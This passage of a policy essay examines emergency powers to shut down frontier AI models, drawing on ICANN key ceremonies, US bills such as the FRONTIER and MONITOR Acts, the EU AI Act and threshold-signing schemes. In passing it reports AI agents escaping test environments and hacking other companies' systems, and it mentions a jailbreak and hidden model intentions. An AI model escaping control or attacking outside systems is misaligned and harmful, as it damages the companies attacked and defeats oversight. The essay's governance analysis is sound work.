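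This arrangement can be inconvenient. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed a ceremony for several days until a locksmith drilled it open. That spring, when the pandemic kept volunteers at home, some of them sent their keys to ICANN in sealed bags and watched by video while staff used them. The staff prepared nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. The decision was sensible, but for one session ICANN alone had everything it needed to operate the key, which the ceremonies are supposed to prevent.

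Both buildings are also in the United States. The ceremonies are therefore better protection against a rogue employee than against the American government.

### ICANN's refusal

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused two days later. He said that ICANN's mission didn't include punishing or sanctioning anyone, whatever the provocation, and that its agreed policies gave it no authority to disconnect a country's domains on its own. Ten days after his refusal, SWIFT cut off seven Russian banks.

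SWIFT was obeying European law, whereas ICANN had received a request from a government with no authority over it. ICANN's narrow mandate made the request easier to refuse, but a legal order from Washington would have been much harder to resist. ICANN faced something closer to such an order when people with American court judgments against Iran tried to seize the country's .ir domain. An appeals court ruled against them in 2016, largely because of the harm to everyone else who relied on the system, but the US government supported ICANN in that case.

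An AI oversight body can't copy ICANN completely, because it has to be able to stop AI systems. But the law could still bar it from doing so as a punishment. If its director could act only on dangers arising from a model, the director could cite that limit to refuse a minister who wanted a system stopped over a trade dispute.

### What a shutdown law has to settle

In the opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes that the June order had no published threshold, no technical finding, no independent review and no way to contest its scope. Krikorian adds that, while enforcing the order, officials had the government's AI testers stop releasing their work.

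Government control has since become more routine, but not much more open. OpenAI got the government's permission for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July, according to the Center for American Progress. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still hadn't published its framework for reviewing models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials are following it.

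A published trigger would at least make clear what officials have to show. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a model attacking computers without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. A model's help with a weapon counts only if that help isn't otherwise publicly available. This condition resembles the incremental-risk test that Anthropic says it passed in June.

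The bill defines the models it covers less carefully. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the summary describes a power for officials to raise that threshold, but not one to lower it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. An emergency power based on this definition could therefore miss some of the models it was written for.

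The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is unclear. The evidence was unclear in June, and Anthropic, which carried the burden, lost. If the government had carried it instead, the models would have become available again at the deadline unless officials had produced a finding that somebody else could check.

A law should also say who pays for a mistake. The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for healthy birds it orders them to kill during a bird flu outbreak, partly because farmers who expect payment are more likely to report sick birds early. Compensating customers for an unjustified AI shutdown would make officials weigh the harm they cause. It could also make them too timid to act on a real danger, so a cap on payments would probably be wise. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders does not provide for compensation.

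### Seventy-two hours, then thirty days

Rasser's July 2026 proposal combines several of these limits in one timetable. A new agency would normally review a powerful model for 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat arose after release, the agency would have 72 hours to verify it and could then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would validate the evidence, and the agency would have to publish a written determination within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The remedy would have to be proportionate to the finding, ranging from a patch and monitoring to an emergency order, and a court could review the result.

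Developers spend months testing their own models, so 72 hours looks far too short. Rasser replies that the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had from the pre-release review. That reply is plausible for something like Amazon's jailbreak, which another team could try to reproduce in an afternoon. It is much less convincing for a claim that a model has hidden intentions, because nobody has a quick and reliable test for those.

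Many people in AI safety object instead that the agency would be political. Rasser wants to build it on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose priorities have changed with the administration and whose leaders can be dismissed at will by the Commerce Secretary. Rasser accepts this criticism of the center today and gives it as the reason for a statute. Congress would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, protect its budget, require unclassified findings and make it seek reauthorisation after some years.

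Fixed terms may protect agency leaders less than they used to. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several agencies meant to be independent while their lawsuits continued, despite laws that limited when a president could dismiss them. An agency's published findings seem more durable, because a president who replaces its leaders can't make its earlier reports disappear.

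Deadlines also work only if the agency can meet them. The center has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024, while one estimate Rasser cites is that a properly equipped version would cost $84 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a similar proposal, concludes that such a gate binds developers only in proportion to the center's capacity. If every unfinished review ends in the developer's favour, a government that wanted no oversight could understaff the agency.

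### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) has the most detailed emergency procedure of the proposals before Congress. The Commerce Secretary could suspend all or part of a model's development, release or internal use. The order could be limited to particular people, uses or channels of access, which would give officials a legal basis for the narrower measures that were missing in June. The Secretary would have to describe the danger in each order, specify the conditions for lifting the order, and lift it if those conditions were met.

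1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. Congress gets a copy within three days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, has to show the developer the information behind the order, and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.
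3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can't issue another on substantially the same facts.
4. To continue, the Secretary needs a full written finding and a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court decides otherwise.

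On paper this is far better than what happened in June, but the same official would make the accusation, choose the hearing officer and decide the outcome. The Secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security, but appoints that under secretary and can ignore the advice.

Courts also could not review a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, well within the provisional period, so no court would have heard Legion LegalTech's argument that officials had exceeded their statutory powers. The Secretary would also not have to publish the provisional order itself.

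Renewals could go on indefinitely. A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, yet presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades. Requiring a new finding every 90 days is a stronger check than yearly renewal by the president, provided the court reads each finding critically.

The bill does address one problem with Rasser's proposal, which would let officials keep using the older powers. The bill's emergency section would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable. But an official could give a different reason. Lutnick's June letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, and the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk. Courts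 would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive, and the Anthropic cases suggest that judges will disagree about motives.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess their safety measures at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would then have evidence from someone other than a competitor, although the developer would pick the verifier. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that government assessors could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier labs.

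### The rules on offer in December 2026

None of the American proposals was law as of 4 December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, and Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

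The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors promise due process and "targeted emergency authority" against serious and immediate dangers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Transformer reports that the bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

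Anthropic has proposed rules of its own. In October *Politico* published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already there. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which asks for more: outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

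| Proposal or law | Who could block a model | On what basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Commerce Secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for up to 45 days | In a House committee, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer hasn't obtained approval | Introduced in the Senate |
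| SAFE AI Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A serious and immediate danger | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, at the government's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | Never introduced; Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |
| Amodei's November proposals | The government | Mandatory risk assessments and outside tests | Published essay |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A judgement that a restriction is necessary and appropriate | In force, with enforcement since 2 August |

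Under the MONITOR Act, a developer must get permission before releasing a model, which reverses the usual burden. This suits harms that can't be undone. It also lets officials punish a company without issuing an order, by delaying permission.

Anthropic's leaked bill goes furthest in the other direction. It would require the government to convince a judge before a shutdown, so there would be much less need for an appeal. A developer accused of endangering the public has an obvious interest in that requirement, but the June order is still a decent argument for it. David Sacks, who defended that order, called Amodei's later plan "regulatory capture".

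The European Commission is the only authority in the table that already has the power. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a systemic risk or take the model off the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce a fine. But the Commission's standard for acting, "necessary and appropriate", is much looser than the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 deaths, so the courts will largely have to define it.

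The first test may come soon. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies' systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the act's research exemption put such tests outside the Commission's authority.

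Other American bills would put the switch elsewhere. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a September draft that combined a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies. If Congress gave two departments the power to act alone, the risk of abuse would increase. If each independently had a 0.1 chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one was corrupt would be 0.19. Adding a second department would reduce the risk only if both had to agree before acting.

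The September draft would also have overridden state AI laws, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done so in the areas it covered. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called another bill, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good. State regulators are useful here because a president can't dismiss them. Transformer reports that the three main bills of December would all leave stronger state laws in place.

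### Acting fast without acting alone

Requiring several people to agree, or a judge to approve, takes time that an emergency may not allow. How much this matters depends on whether the developer cooperates. A developer that agrees there is a danger can stop its model in minutes, as long as it has kept the ability to do so. The July kill-switch bill would require the largest developers to keep that ability, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A government order matters most when the developer disagrees or conceals the problem. In those cases there is often time to spend a few hours checking the evidence, but not if a model is already helping somebody attack a power grid.

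American surveillance law has a compromise for cases like that. The attorney general can approve emergency wiretaps on a suspected spy, but must apply to a special court soon afterwards. Congress set the deadline for applying at 24 hours in 1978, then extended it to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. The court is only a partial model because it hears mainly from the government and rarely refuses its requests. Still, seven days is much shorter than the 45 days a developer could wait under the FRONTIER Act.

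Threshold signing allows a similar compromise. The rules could let any two of five keyholders suspend a model for 72 hours but require four to extend the suspension. With the earlier figures, the chance that two or more holders are corrupt is 8 per cent, but two could do only three days of harm. The chance that four or more are corrupt is 0.05 per cent. If too few holders could be reached to extend a suspension, access would return automatically. The rules would also have to forbid a second suspension on the same facts, or the same two people could keep a model offline by issuing a new order every three days.

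Three days is still a long time for a hospital to lose a model it relies on. The two-person power should therefore be limited to what the danger requires. Two keyholders might be able to restrict hacking requests or suspend named accounts, while a complete shutdown would need three or more from the start. If a model might help cause a pandemic, it makes sense to accept more false alarms, because acting late would do so much more harm.

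### What allies would need

Nearly all these schemes protect other countries less than they protect the developer. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, only the developer could request a hearing or apply to have an order lifted. A hospital in Manchester would depend on an American company's willingness to argue with its own government, and in June Anthropic chose to negotiate.

Rasser hopes that allies will trust an American process if it is public, predictable and open to court review. The plan begins with mutual recognition, in which each government accepts the others' security evaluations of a model. Common test standards would come next, and joint export controls much later. An existing network of AI measurement bodies has ten members, and Rasser would add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Allies would learn more about the American models they already use, and developers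 wouldn't have to repeat the same tests in every country.

It is somewhat encouraging that the United States and the European Union now rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, though it took them about two decades to get there, and each can still send its own inspectors. Such trust can also fail. Foreign aviation regulators had relied heavily on American certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. After the plane's second fatal crash, in March 2019, many grounded it before the Americans did, and Europe carried out its own review before letting it fly again.

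Allies can't check an evaluation if they can't test the model. In June, Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to both Anthropic models in the middle of its work, and Conner lists as an open question whether the administration's unpublished framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An exemption for allied testing bodies would be a very small concession for Washington and would let those bodies say publicly when an American finding looked wrong.

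Mutual recognition still leaves the United States in control of the switch. An ally with good reason to worry would want advance notice, continued service for hospitals and power grids, and the right to appeal in its own name. It might also want some of the signing keys. If a shutdown abroad needed three of five signatures and allied governments appointed three of the signers, the United States couldn't cut off their hospitals alone. It would probably reject that arrangement for its most capable models, since it would also let allies block the shutdown of a dangerous one. It might agree to require those signatures for extending a foreign shutdown beyond the first few days.

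Gomes argues for a broader international body, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This would give countries without frontier models or large data centres a say. The nuclear agency's experience suggests that inspection is easier to share than enforcement. Its inspectors can report a violation, but only the UN Security Council can impose binding penalties, and any of the council's five permanent members can veto them. The United States and China, the only countries that train frontier models at scale, are both permanent members.
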